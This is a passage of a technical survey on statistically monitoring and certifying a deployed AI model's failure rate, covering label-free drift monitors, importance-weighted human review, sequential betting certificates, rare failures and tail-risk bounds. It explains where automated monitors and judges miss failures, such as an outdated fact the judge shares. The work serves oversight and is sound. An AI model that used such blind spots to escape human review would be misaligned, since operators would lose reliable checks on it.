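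Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on hospital records, where the task was to predict deaths within 14 days. The patient data drifted over several years but the model's accuracy barely fell, and D3M correctly raised no alarms, while methods that measure only changes in the data raised many. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added patients over 85, its accuracy fell, and D3M detected the change more often as the share of older patients grew. On three public datasets, with batches of 50 cases, D3M detected 69% to 99% of harmful changes.

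D3M assumes that the harm comes from a change in the inputs, such as more patients over 85, and that the same patient would still have the same outcome. It also needs its special last layer, so it does not yet work for models that classify through a prompt, let alone for an assistant that writes free text.

### A rise in failures that no label-free monitor can detect

Suppose 5% of the assistant's conversations are about the deadline for voter registration in one state. The assistant gives the right date, and the judge doesn't flag these conversations. Then the state moves the deadline forward by a week. Users keep asking the same questions, and the assistant keeps giving the same answer with the same confidence. The judge also learned the old date, so its scores don't change.

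If 1% of these conversations failed before and all of them fail now, the assistant's failure rate rises from 3.9% to about 8.9%. But the judge still flags 10% of conversations, so the lower bound of Amoukou and colleagues stays at $10\%-7\%=3\%$. The uncertainty that Schirmer and colleagues use would not change. A disagreement test like D3M would not detect the change either, because all versions of the model learned from the same old data.

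No cleverer method could do better with this information. Let $X_i$ stand for everything a monitor can see about the $i$-th conversation without a label, including the judge's score. The sequence $X_1,X_2,\dots$ has the same distribution whether or not the deadline moved. A label-free monitor decides using only this sequence, perhaps with some random numbers of its own. Therefore

$$P(\text{alarm by time } t\mid\text{new deadline})=P(\text{alarm by time } t\mid\text{old deadline})\le\alpha .$$

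If the monitor has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, it has at most a 5% chance of ever detecting this failure. More judges and more unlabelled conversations don't change this. For the same reason, a label-free method cannot give a useful certificate. If it has at most a 5% chance of wrongly certifying the assistant under the new deadline, it has at most a 5% chance of certifying the assistant under the old one.

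The assumption of Amoukou and colleagues holds in this example because the share of false flags has not changed, and so does the weaker assumption of Schirmer and colleagues. Those assumptions protect against false alarms, but they don't guarantee that the monitor will detect a real problem. D3M's assumption fails because the correct answer to the same question has changed.

A judge that looked up the current deadline would catch the error, but only because its scores would then depend on new information about the world. The operator would have to know in advance which facts to look up, and the judge could still miss other failures.

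Uniform random review does not require such foresight. About five of the 100 answers reviewed each day would concern the deadline, so reviewers would find about nine failures a day instead of four. At the best bet's average growth rate, an alarm for the 5% limit would take about 230 reviews, or a little over two days. But this works only if the reviewers check the answers against the new date. If they use last year's list, they will pass the wrong answers, as the judge does.

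## Choosing which outputs to review

Under uniform review, 90 of the 100 daily reviews go to unflagged conversations, of which only 1% fail. The operator already uses the judge's predictions to reduce the variance of the estimate, and can also use them to choose which conversations people review. The estimate stays unbiased if every conversation has a known, positive chance of review, so this choice affects only how many labels the operator needs.

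### The best review probabilities

Only one term in the earlier formula for the variance of the corrected loss depends on the review rule, and that term is $E[(L-g(X))^2/q(X)]$. If $e(x)$ is the judge's root-mean-square error on outputs like $x$, this term equals $E[e(X)^2/q(X)]$. The operator wants to minimize it while keeping the average review probability $E[q(X)]$ within the budget $B$.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $(E[UV])^2\le E[U^2]\,E[V^2]$, solves this in one line. With $U=e/\sqrt q$ and $V=\sqrt q$,

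$$\bigl(E[e(X)]\bigr)^2\;\le\;E\!\left[\frac{e(X)^2}{q(X)}\right]E[q(X)]\;\le\;B\;E\!\left[\frac{e(X)^2}{q(X)}\right].$$

So no rule can bring the term below $(E[e(X)])^2/B$. A rule reaches this minimum if it spends the whole budget and $U$ is proportional to $V$, which means that

$$q^*(x)=B\,\frac{e(x)}{E[e(X)]}.$$

If this exceeds 1 for some outputs, the operator reviews all of those and divides the remaining budget among the others in the same way. Xu and colleagues prove the result for their betting wealth, and survey statisticians call this rule Neyman allocation. When the judge predicts the expected loss exactly, $e(x)$ is the standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ of the loss around that prediction. For an output that fails with probability $p$, this is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

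In the running example, the standard deviation is 0.458 for flagged conversations and 0.099 for unflagged ones. Flagged conversations fail 30 times as often, but their standard deviation is only 4.6 times as large. The best review probabilities are therefore about 3.4% and 0.73%, or 34 flagged and 66 unflagged conversations a day. This lowers the variance per conversation from 3.00 to 1.84, so 61 reviews a day give the same precision as 100 chosen uniformly at random.

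The table compares this rule with four others. All of them use the judge's exact predictions, 0.3 and 0.01. The last column gives the time to certify a risk below 5% at the best fixed bet's average growth rate.

| Review rule | Flagged / unflagged reviews a day | Variance per conversation | Days to a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10 / 90 | 3.00 | 17 |
| Equal split | 50 / 50 | 2.03 | 15 |
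| Best (in proportion to the standard deviation) | 34 / 66 | 1.84 | 13 |
| In proportion to the predicted failure rate | 77 / 23 | 3.76 | 31 |
| Half uniform, half predicted failure rate | 43 / 57 | 1.91 | 14 |

Under the rule in the fourth row, a conversation that looks 30 times as suspicious is 30 times as likely to be reviewed. This works worse than ignoring the judge when choosing what to review, although many people would try it first. An unflagged conversation has a 0.26% chance of review, so each unflagged failure that reviewers find counts as 390 failures. They find one about every four days, and it adds 3.9 percentage points to that day's estimate.

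This is a general problem with reviewing in proportion to suspicion. If the judge's predicted probability $p(X)$ is correct, the rule is $q=Bp/R$, and

$$E\!\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{q}\right]=\frac RB\,E[1-p]=\frac{R(1-R)}{B}.$$

The right-hand side is what uniform review would give if the judge predicted the same failure rate for every output, and it doesn't depend on how well the judge separates good outputs from bad ones. Uniform review with the real predictions gives $(R-E[p^2])/B$, which is never larger, because $E[p^2]$ is at least $R^2$. Reviewing in proportion to suspicion therefore removes any benefit from the judge's predictions.

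### Log-growth as a measure of speed

Each waiting time in the table is log 20 divided by the *log-growth*, $G$, which is the expected logarithm of the factor by which one conversation multiplies the wealth. Gamblers and investors call maximising $G$ the Kelly criterion. Xu and colleagues note that it also minimises the expected time to reach a threshold, in the limit of a very high threshold.

The exact log-growth is awkward to maximise, so they use the inequality $\log(1+x)\ge x-x^2$, which holds for $x\ge-1/2$. Let $\Delta=\theta-R$ be the gap between the limit and the true risk, and let $V$ be the variance of the corrected loss. Then

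$$G\;\ge\;\lambda\Delta-\lambda^2(\Delta^2+V),$$

and the best bet for this lower bound, $\lambda=\Delta/\bigl(2(\Delta^2+V)\bigr)$, guarantees a log-growth of at least

$$\frac{\Delta^2}{4(\Delta^2+V)} .$$

The review rule affects the guaranteed growth only through $V$, so the rule that minimises the variance also maximises that growth. The guarantee is conservative; in the running example, it implies a certificate in about 18 days under the best rule, whereas the exact calculation gives 13 days.

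The inequality also requires the bet to be at most half the usual cap, which can make the variance a poor guide to the waiting time. The best rule cuts the variance by 39% but the waiting time by only about a quarter, because an unflagged failure now has a weight of 136 instead of 100 and the bettor has to guard against it. The suspicious rule has about the same variance as uniform review with a constant prediction, but it takes 31 days instead of 22 because of its weights of 390. Like the equal split, the best rule also delays the certificate for a flawless assistant, from 60 reviews to about 82.

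### When the operator has to estimate the rule

Nobody knows $\sigma(x)$ in advance. Xu and colleagues bound what this ignorance costs. Take the guaranteed growth of an ideal bettor who knows the best review rule, prediction and bet, and subtract that of an operator who learns all three from past labels. After $t$ outputs, the total shortfall is at most

$$\text{Reg}_t+\text{constant}\times\sum_{i=1}^{t}\Bigl(E\,|q_i-q^*|+E\bigl[(g_i-g^*)^2\bigr]\Bigr).$$

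The first term, the *regret*, is the growth lost by not using the best fixed bet in hindsight. Standard online learning algorithms make it grow more slowly than $t$, so the average shortfall goes to zero if the estimated rule and predictions converge to the ideal ones. The theorem requires every review probability to stay above a fixed floor, and the constant grows as the floor shrinks.

For the variance we can be more precise. If the judge's predictions are exact and a rule $q$ spends the same budget as $q^*$, its extra variance is

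$$\left(\frac{E[\sigma(X)]}{B}\right)^{2}E\!\left[\frac{(q(X)-q^*(X))^2}{q(X)}\right].$$

Small errors add very little variance because they are squared. But because of the division by $q$, reviewing an output too rarely adds much more variance than reviewing it too often. Over three-quarters of the suspicious rule's extra variance comes from reviewing unflagged conversations too rarely.

Suppose the judge predicts a failure rate of 0.1% for unflagged conversations when the true rate is 1%. If the operator sets the review probabilities from these predictions, the variance is 2.5, still lower than under uniform review. With a predicted rate of 0.01%, the variance is 5.2. An operator who estimates the rates from labels can also easily underestimate them. Even under the best rule, there is about a 50% chance that a day's 66 unflagged reviews contain no failures. The estimated standard deviation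 would then be zero, and an operator who relied on it would stop reviewing unflagged conversations and never find out that the estimate was wrong.

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, prevent this by mixing the estimated rule with uniform review. By default, they give each rule half the weight when labels arrive one at a time. Every output then has at least half the chance of review it would have under uniform review, so the part of the variance that depends on the rule is at most twice as large as under uniform review. Mixing reduces the variance of the badly overconfident rule from 5.2 to 2.0.

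For yes-or-no labels, they measure uncertainty as $2\min(p,1-p)$. When every $p$ is below one half, this is proportional to the predicted failure rate, so without mixing, the rule would be the same as the suspicious rule in the table. With the default mix, the rule's variance is 1.91, close to the minimum, so the uniform half of the mix is useful even when the judge's predictions are perfect.

In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) instead use data to choose the mix of uncertainty-based and uniform review. They estimate the judge's squared error for each output, then choose the rule with the lowest estimated variance from a range between fully uncertainty-based and fully uniform. Since the error estimates may be wrong, they minimise the worst-case variance over a set of possible errors. In survey data with few labels for training, the uncertainty-based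 rule was less precise than uniform review, while the robust rule was at least as precise as either. As the training data grew, the robust rule moved away from uniform review.

They also tried three text-labelling tasks in which GPT-4o, an older language model, had stated its confidence in each answer. Reviewing outputs with probability proportional to the model's stated doubt often gave wide intervals, because the model was overconfident and some review probabilities were tiny. The robust rule was almost never worse than uniform review. But its theoretical guarantee holds only in the limit of many outputs, and the result is sensitive to how large a set of errors the operator allows for.

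### How much it helps in practice

Zrnic and Candès report substantial savings in labels when the judge is already well trained. They estimated approval of two politicians' messaging from a survey taken after the 2020 US election, using a model that predicted each person's answer from their background. Uncertainty-based review needed about 25% fewer labels than uniform review with the same model. The saving was 20% to 25% in a study of protein structures and over 60% in census data. But the census analysis estimated the relationship between age and income, for which some people's labels matter far more than others', so we can't expect a similar saving when estimating an average failure rate.

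With the survey model trained on only ten examples, uncertainty-based review needed about a sixth more labels than uniform review. When the model was retrained after every 100 new labels, uncertainty-based review needed 30% to 35% fewer labels than uniform review. However, uniform review kept the original model in that comparison, so the saving reflects both better predictions and the choice of what to label.

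Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, separated the effect of choosing which outputs to review from the effect of retraining the model by running the same code with different mixes. Fully uniform review gave slightly narrower intervals than the default half-and-half mix. On politeness scores, wine ratings and a synthetic dataset, uniform review was about as good as the mix and often slightly better. In these experiments, most of the sequential method's benefit probably came from retraining the model.

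The paper also proves a theorem about rules that set each review probability from past data without looking at the current output, so the result does not show that uniform review is best in general. An online learning algorithm adjusts this probability between a floor and the budget rate, and it converges to the budget rate. This happens because, if every output in a round has the same chance $p$ of review, the variance term is $E[(L-g)^2]/p$, which falls as $p$ rises, so the highest allowed value is best.

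The theorem doesn't cover rules that use the current output, and Neyman allocation gains only by using it. In the running example, a rule that doesn't use the judge's flag must treat all conversations alike, so its variance can't fall below 3.00. Because the budget rate is a ceiling in every round, the theorem also excludes a rule that saves reviews in quiet weeks and uses them after an update. Sfyraki and Wang's experiments are better evidence against uncertainty-based review than the theorem, but they tested particular uncertainty scores, not the ideal rule.

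Gao and colleagues come closer to the ideal rule by learning the standard deviation of the human label directly:

1. Review uniformly until there are at least 30 labels.
2. Use the past labels, weighted by their review probabilities, to estimate each output's expected label and standard deviation.
3. Review in proportion to the estimated standard deviation, but never below a fixed floor. Scale the probabilities to fit the budget, which requires no labels.

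They prove that if the standard deviations were known, no rule that also used the history could achieve a lower variance with the same floor and budget. Past labels are useful for choosing reviews only because they help to estimate $\sigma$.

They measured how often the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with the human choices in Chatbot Arena, a dataset in which people choose between two chatbot answers. Their method needed about 870 labels for an interval ten percentage points wide. The strongest alternative, the robust rule of Li and colleagues adapted to betting, needed about 1,100. The 21% reduction in labels comes from the whole method, including how it combines the judges and places its bets.

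In simulations that varied only the review rule, reviewing by the learned standard deviation needed 10.4% fewer labels than uniform review and did almost as well as using the true standard deviations. Reviewing where the judges were undecided on average was about as good as uniform review, and reviewing where they disagreed with each other was much worse. Disagreement is a poor guide because judges can agree on a wrong answer or differ about one that is easy for a person.

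These results are less contradictory than they look, because the possible gain varies greatly between datasets. Gao and colleagues show that if no probability hits its floor or ceiling, the best rule lowers the variance by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\sigma(X))}{B}.$$

Choosing which outputs to review has no advantage over sampling them uniformly if all outputs are equally unpredictable. If flagged conversations fail 10% of the time and unflagged ones 3%, the best rule needs 96 reviews to match 100 uniformly sampled ones, and errors in estimating the rule could easily cancel that saving. If the rates are 30% and 0.1%, the best rule needs only 25 reviews.

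Many of the published tests use labels that split roughly evenly. The agreement rate on Chatbot Arena was 62%, and the share of misinformation and the average political leaning in Gao and colleagues' other tests were near one half. A label with a probability between 20% and 80% has a standard deviation between 0.4 and 0.5, so reviewing some outputs more often than others can't help much unless the judge is nearly certain about many of them. Failures of a good assistant are rare, so $\sigma$ can vary more. But the operator will also see few failures from which to estimate $\sigma$, so choosing a substantial share of the reviewed outputs uniformly at random is a sensible default.

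### When labels have different costs

So far every review has cost the same. If reviewing output $x$ costs $c(x)$ and the budget limits the average cost, the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument gives

$$q^*(x)\;\propto\;\frac{e(x)}{\sqrt{c(x)}} .$$

Suppose a flagged conversation takes four times as long to review as an unflagged one, and the team could review 100 conversations a day if all of them were unflagged. The team should then review about 13 flagged and 49 unflagged conversations a day.

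The judge may cost money too. Sfyraki and Wang describe a 2025 method by Anastasios Angelopoulos and others that drops the fixed label budget and instead optimises how often to obtain an expert label rather than a cheap one. We can see the trade-off in a simple case. Let a judge's prediction cost $c_J$ and a human review $c_H$, and suppose the operator may choose how many conversations to have judged. With exact predictions and uniform review of the judged conversations, the best review probability is

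$$q=\sqrt{\frac{c_J}{c_H}\cdot\frac{E[\sigma(X)^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(g(X))}} .$$

If a judge's prediction costs a thousandth as much as a human review, the operator should have humans review about 6% of the judged conversations. Reaching a given precision this way costs only about 6% less than it would with 1% reviewed, so the exact share matters little when the judge is this cheap.

Human reviewers can also differ in cost and accuracy. Let $A$ be an ordinary reviewer's verdict and $L$ an expert's. The operator can correct the judge with ordinary reviews and the ordinary reviewers with expert ones:

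$$\hat L=g+\frac{Z_1}{q_1}(A-g)+\frac{Z_2}{q_2}(L-A).$$

Here $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent coin flips, with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, that decide which outputs are reviewed. An output selected for expert review also needs an ordinary verdict. Suppose an expert review costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, and the judge's mean squared error is about 0.03 against either kind of verdict. If ordinary reviewers are wrong on 0.3% of conversations, using both kinds of reviewer reduces the cost of a given precision by more than half. If they are wrong on more than about 1.3%, which is a third of the assistant's failure rate, using only experts is cheaper.

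### Choosing from a fixed set of questions

Before launching a new version, the operator might test it on a fixed set of questions. In this case, the operator chooses which question to ask next, rather than whether to review the next conversation that arrives. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) study this case in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They use older models' records to predict whether the new model will answer each question correctly.

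Suppose there are $N$ questions, $\hat p_i$ is the predicted chance of a correct answer to question $i$, and $q(i)$ is the chance of asking it next. If the draw selects question $I$, and $C_I$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the estimate of the model's accuracy is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat p_i+\frac{C_I-\hat p_I}{N\,q(I)} .$$

The estimate is again the average prediction plus a weighted correction. The variance-minimising rule asks each question with probability proportional to $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$, where $p_i$ is its true chance of a correct answer. An earlier method by Wu, Nair and Candès combines this rule with choosing questions to improve the predictions, but it guarantees coverage only when the number of questions is fixed in advance. Hsu and Shekhar derive the same rule from a lower bound on log-growth.

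But the rule can backfire when the operator bets, because small sampling probabilities force small bets here too. For example, if the rule selects one question a tenth as often as uniform sampling would, the largest possible bet against the hypothesis that the model is 95% accurate falls from 0.51 to 0.09.

In simulations with 500 questions, Hsu and Shekhar found that betting with a sampling rule chosen for fast growth needed many more questions than betting with uniform sampling. This happened even when they gave the rule the true probabilities, so bad predictions weren't the cause. They also tried bets based on likelihood ratios, which compare how probable each answer is under the predicted accuracies and under the closest accuracies that fit the hypothesis. These bets don't divide by $q(I)$, so questions that are unlikely to be sampled don't restrict them in the same way, and they usually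 needed fewer questions when the true probabilities were known.

No rule was best in all five simulated settings when the predictions were learned from older models. The likelihood-ratio bets degraded more when the new model differed from the old ones, because wrong predictions directly reduce their growth. Ordinary bets with uniform sampling were competitive in every setting.

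## Rare failures and the worst losses

A limit of 5% may be reasonable for ordinary mistakes, but an operator might tolerate dangerous medical advice in only one conversation in 1,000. With the largest allowed bet, certifying this lower limit takes 2,995 clean reviews, or 30 days at 100 reviews a day, compared with 59 reviews for the 5% limit. For a small limit $\theta$, the number of clean reviews needed is about $\log(1/\alpha)/\theta$, or roughly $3/\theta$ when $\alpha$ is 5%.

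The repeated looks are not what makes this expensive. An operator who planned to look only once would also need 2,995 clean reviews, because a system that fails once in 1,000 conversations has a 5% chance of getting through that many without a failure. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove that no other method does better on average. Their theorem covers any test that wrongly rejects the hypothesis with probability at most $\alpha$ and is certain to reject it eventually if it is false. For independent observations from a fixed distribution, such a test needs on average at least

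$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\mathrm{KL}_{\inf}}$$

observations. Here $\mathrm{KL}_{\inf}$ is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and any distribution that fits the hypothesis. It measures how much evidence one observation gives, on average, against the rival that is hardest to rule out. For a flawless assistant, that rival is a system that fails exactly a share $\theta$ of the time, and the divergence is $-\log(1-\theta)$. The bound is then 2,994.2 reviews, so the betting certificate is within one review of the best possible.

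An assistant that sometimes fails needs far more reviews. If its true failure rate is one in 2,000, half the limit, 2,995 reviews have a 78% chance of including at least one failure. The certificate takes about 19,500 reviews, or more than six months, at the average growth rate of the best fixed bet.

### Why a better judge does not remove the cost

An operator might hope that a very good automated judge would make most of these reviews unnecessary. To see why it can't, take the wealth of Xu and colleagues with the judge's predictions included. Whatever the judge predicts, one output multiplies this wealth by $1+\lambda(\theta-R)$ on average. The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), so the log-growth $G$ satisfies

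$$G\le\log\bigl(1+\lambda(\theta-R)\bigr)\le\log(1+\lambda\theta).$$

The bet can be at most $1/(1/q-\theta)$, where $q$ is now the smallest review probability. Substituting this cap gives

$$G\le-\log(1-\theta q)\approx\theta q .$$

The smallest review probability cannot exceed the average one, which is at most the budget $B$. The wealth therefore needs on average at least about $\log(1/\alpha)/(\theta B)$ outputs to reach $1/\alpha$. At $B$ labels per output, that is

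$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\theta}$$

labels. The budget cancels, and the accuracy of the judge never enters. In the running example, the bound is about 300,000 conversations and 3,000 labels, which uniform review of a flawless assistant attains.

The theorem of Agrawal and colleagues shows that this result doesn't depend on the kind of bet. Suppose the review rule is fixed and the operator wants to distinguish a flawless assistant from one that fails at random in one conversation in 1,000, whatever the judge predicts. The judge's scores look the same for both, so only the reviewed labels can tell them apart. Each clean label gives evidence of $-\log(1-\theta)$, so the operator again needs about 2,995 labels. The failures may occur in conversations where the judge predicts none, and the operator can rule this out only by reviewing such conversations.

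An assumption about the judge would remove the need for most of the reviews. Suppose the judge flags 1% of conversations, and the operator assumes that these contain at least 90% of all failures. The operator then only has to show that flagged failures make up less than 0.09% of all conversations, which means that fewer than 9% of flagged conversations fail. This takes only 32 clean reviews. But the operator would be relying on unflagged failures making up less than the remaining 0.01%, and checking that directly would take about 29,700 clean reviews.

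### Estimating a rare rate is easier than certifying it

A judge is much more useful for estimating the failure rate. Suppose the assistant fails once in 1,000 conversations and the flagged 1% contain 90% of the failures. The assistant fails in 9% of flagged conversations and about 0.01% of unflagged ones. The optimal rule reviews conversations in proportion to the standard deviation of the loss, so reviewers see about 22 flagged and 78 unflagged conversations each day. This reduces the variance per conversation more than fivefold, to 0.0165 from 0.0920 under uniform review with the same judge. With the optimal rule, 18 reviews a day therefore give the same precision as 100 under uniform review.

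As in the earlier example, the same rule delays the certificate for a flawless assistant, because unflagged conversations have only a 0.78% chance of review. The table shows how many labels are needed to certify a rate below one in 1,000, at the best fixed bet's average growth rate. The flagged 1% of conversations contains 90% of any failures.

| True failure rate | Uniform review, no judge | This judge and its optimal rule | Lower bound for any judge |
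|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | about 3,800 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 2,000 | about 19,500 | about 10,300 | about 6,000 |

In the second row, the judge nearly halves the number of labels because it explains most of the failures reviewers find. The lower bound there is $\log(1/\alpha)/(\theta-R)$, which follows from the first inequality for $G$. An operator with a good judge can therefore estimate a rare failure rate fairly precisely long before they can certify that it is below a limit.

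### Loss quantiles

An average loss of 1% could mean a trivial flaw in every conversation or a complete failure in one of every hundred. To tell these apart, the operator can look at a *loss quantile*, a level that only a given share of losses exceed. For a share $p$, define

$$Q(p)=\min\{x:\ P(L\le x)\ge p\}.$$

It follows that $Q(p)\le x$ exactly when $P(L>x)\le 1-p$. To bound a quantile, the operator only has to bound the probability that the loss exceeds $x$. This probability is a failure rate if every loss above $x$ counts as a failure, so all the earlier methods apply. Showing that the 99% quantile is at most 0.5 takes 299 reviews with no loss above 0.5. Showing the same for the 99.9% quantile takes 2,995, because the failure rate must then be shown to be at most 0.1% instead of 1%.

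The operator must fix the level $x$ before the labels arrive, because trying many levels and reporting the lowest one that passes inflates the error just as repeated looks do. A *confidence band* bounds $P(L\le x)$ for every $x$ simultaneously, so the operator can choose the level after seeing the labels.

*Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing* (Howard and Ramdas, 2019) constructs such bands for independent losses from one unchanging distribution. It starts with a single quantile. If $x$ is the true 95% quantile of a continuous distribution, each loss has a 95% chance of being at or below $x$. As with the failure rate, the values of $x$ that a sequential test has not yet rejected form a confidence sequence. By one of the paper's formulas, after 3,000 reviews the true 95% quantile lies between the 209th and the 92nd largest loss.

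For all levels and all times at once, they prove that with probability at least 95% the observed share of losses at or below any level never differs from the true share by more than

$$0.85\sqrt{\frac{\log\log(et)+8.12}{t}} .$$

After 3,000 reviews this is five percentage points, about twice the width of the classical band for a single look. Covering every level makes the bounds much looser for the worst losses, and the upper bound on the 95% quantile is now the largest loss seen. Howard and Ramdas also give a more complicated band that is narrower for extreme quantiles. In their simulations, an algorithm based on single-quantile sequences needed roughly five to fifty times fewer samples than earlier methods to choose between ten sources. An operator could use it to choose the candidate model with the lowest 95% loss quantile.

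*Uniform mean estimation for monotonic processes* (Clerico, Flynn and Rebeschini, 2025) uses betting to obtain bands that are often tighter. The method assigns an imaginary bettor to every level between 0 and 1 and averages the bettors' wealth. This average gives a bound at each individual level only because $P(L\le x)$ cannot fall as $x$ rises, so a large error at one level would also appear at nearby levels. The bands adapt to the small variance of rare events. If 3,000 reviews find no loss above 0.5, the formula bounds the probability of a loss above 0.6 by 0.33%, compared with 0.1% for a test of one level fixed in advance and 5% for the constant-width band.

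### Bands when conditions change or review is uneven

If the assistant changes over time, there is no single loss distribution to estimate. Mineiro and Howard (2023), in *Time-uniform confidence bands for the CDF under nonstationarity*, instead bound its running average,

$$\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}P(L_i\le x\mid\text{past}),$$

for every level $x$ and every time $t$. No method can guarantee that such a band will shrink. Losses can keep arriving in an ever narrower interval around some level, so that any fixed grid of levels is eventually too coarse. Mineiro and Howard therefore call their bands "always valid and sometimes trivial".

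The method bounds the running average on a series of grids, each twice as fine as the last, and divides the permitted error among all the grid points. For a level between two points, it uses the bound from a neighbouring point, since the distribution function cannot decrease. The bands work well if losses are spread out, but they need more data if most losses lie in a small part of the range. This is a drawback when monitoring a good assistant, whose losses will mostly be close to zero. In simulations with an unchanging distribution, a simpler band was narrower when the losses were concentrated enough.

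*Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) removes this dependence on scale by splitting the range at the observed losses instead of at fixed points. The width of the band at a given level depends on how many splits it takes to locate that level. If continuous losses arrive in random order, the number of splits grows only logarithmically, and the width shrinks at a rate of $\sqrt{\log t/t}$. But if every new loss is larger than all earlier ones, as could happen in a steadily worsening system, each loss splits the interval above the current maximum, and the bound on still larger losses becomes useless.

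Reviewers can avoid the problem by using a few fixed grades. If the only possible losses are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, repeated grades cause no new splits, and the band of Hultberg and colleagues shrinks no matter how the system changes. A simpler option is to run four separate tests, one for each boundary between grades, and give each a quarter of the permitted error. Certifying any one boundary then takes about 46% more clean reviews than if it were the only one tested. The operator can also set a different limit for each boundary, such as 5% for minor flaws and 0.1% for the worst grade.

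Importance weighting extends the bands to uneven review. In place of the yes-or-no value $\mathbf 1\{L\le x\}$, the operator uses

$$\frac{Z}{q(X)}\,\mathbf 1\{L\le x\},$$

which has the right average by the same argument as before. As with the weighted successes earlier, a lower bound on the share of losses at or below $x$ gives an upper bound on the share above it, without a known limit on the weights.

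Mineiro and Howard tested their weighted band on a simulation in which early outcomes pull later ones towards 0 or 1. Outcomes with positive weight drifted separately from those with zero weight, so most of the raw data ended up near one extreme and the target distribution near the other. The band still contained the target distribution. They also compared two ways of computing the bound at each level. With moderately variable weights, the slower method took 25 seconds for 1,000 levels and gave a maximum width of 0.09, while the faster method took one second and gave 0.10.

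Waudby-Smith and colleagues give a weighted band for a distribution that stays fixed while the review rule changes. Unlike Mineiro and Howard's band, it is guaranteed to converge to the true distribution if the weights are bounded. In their simulation, only half of the observations counted towards the target, and the band narrowed around the true distribution as the number of observations grew from 1,000 to 100,000.

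The noise from weighting can make a band much wider. In the running example, with uniform 1% review, the formula of Waudby-Smith and colleagues allows an error of about 14 percentage points at the 95% quantile after a month. Uniform review doesn't require weights, and the unweighted band allows an error of five points on the same 3,000 reviewed conversations. The weighted band is for operators who review some conversations more often than others for another reason, such as to get a more precise average.

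### The average of the worst losses

A quantile bound describes how often a loss exceeds a level, but not by how much. Banks and some AI researchers therefore use the average of the worst losses, known as *expected shortfall* or *conditional value at risk*. *SHARP* (2026), a method for measuring social harms of language models, uses the average over the worst 5% of prompts as its main safety measure for comparing models.

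When losses lie between 0 and 1, the operator can bound this average with the methods already described. The average of the worst share $1-p$ of losses equals

$$\min_z\left\{z+\frac{E[\max(L-z,0)]}{1-p}\right\},$$

so any $z$ fixed in advance gives an upper bound. Suppose the operator picks $z=0.5$, and 2,995 reviews find no loss above it. The excess over 0.5 can be at most 0.5, so its average is below 0.0005. Dividing by 0.05 gives 0.01, and the worst 5% of losses average at most 0.51. For the worst 0.1%, the operator must divide by 0.001, and the bound rises to 1, which is no information at all.

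With unbounded losses, even the ordinary average has no useful upper bound without further assumptions. Suppose the loss is the dollar cost of correcting an error, and one conversation in a million costs $10 million. This adds $10 to the average cost of a conversation and $200 to the average of the worst 5%. Yet a sample of 3,000 reviewed conversations would include none of these 99.7% of the time, and a still rarer and larger loss could raise both averages by any amount. Quantiles do not have this problem, because a one-in-a-million event can change the probability of exceeding a level by at most one in a million.

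*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows, through the Bahadur–Savage theorem, that a confidence interval for the mean has infinite expected length if it is valid for every distribution with a finite mean. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) shows that restricting losses to non-negative values does not help with upper bounds. One of its solutions is to assume a known limit on the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) also assumes a known limit on a moment, such as the variance. For the average of the worst losses, *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures* (2020) constructs anytime-valid intervals for heavy-tailed distributions. These intervals were typically narrower than those based on cutting off extreme values. But labels alone can't confirm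 a limit on the variance, because the one-in-a-million loss would break the limit without appearing in the sample.

Alarms remain possible, since large unseen losses can only make the true average higher. Mineiro (2022), in *A lower confidence sequence for the changing mean*, gives a lower bound on the running average of non-negative losses that holds however large they can be. *On E-Backtesting* (2026) studies a similar test for banks that report both a quantile $z$ and an average $r$ of the losses beyond it. Its basic measure of evidence is

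$$e=\frac{\max(L-z,0)}{(1-p)(r-z)} .$$

If an operator reports a 95% quantile of $20 and an average of $100 for the worst 5% of losses, a $100 loss gives $e=20$ and a loss below $20 gives $e=0$. The average of $e$ is at most 1 if the report is correct and above 1 if the true average of the worst losses exceeds $100. A bettor can therefore multiply their wealth by $1-\lambda+\lambda e$ after each loss, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.

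If the reported quantile is wrong, this test can raise a false alarm even when the reported average is not too low. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) presents a test that needs no reported quantile. The test computes the wealth for every candidate path of quantiles in a chosen model and uses the smallest. If the model contains the true path, the smallest wealth can't exceed that path's wealth, so it is still an e-process. The guarantee fails if the model doesn't contain the true path.

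An operator who wants a certificate but has no credible assumption about extreme costs can count every cost above $1,000 as $1,000. The capped average has an ordinary upper bound, and a separate test can bound how often costs exceed the cap. The operator needs other evidence, such as the terms of an insurance policy or a legal limit on damages, to determine how expensive those rare cases are.

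## Setting a safety threshold with limited human review

An operator who finds that the assistant fails too often can filter its answers. An automated judge gives each draft answer a harm score, and the software sends a standard reply in place of any answer that scores above a cutoff. A stricter cutoff lets fewer bad answers through but blocks more good ones. The operator then needs the same scarce labels both to choose the cutoff and to measure the risk.

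If the threshold is set at the least strict value that keeps the failure rate in past labels within the limit, the true failure rate will often be above the limit. The observed rate at that threshold is right at the limit, so the true rate exceeds the limit if sampling error has made the observed rate even slightly too low. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) reports tests in which thresholds chosen from observed rates alone exceeded their stated limit in up to 73% of trials.

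### Risk-controlling prediction sets

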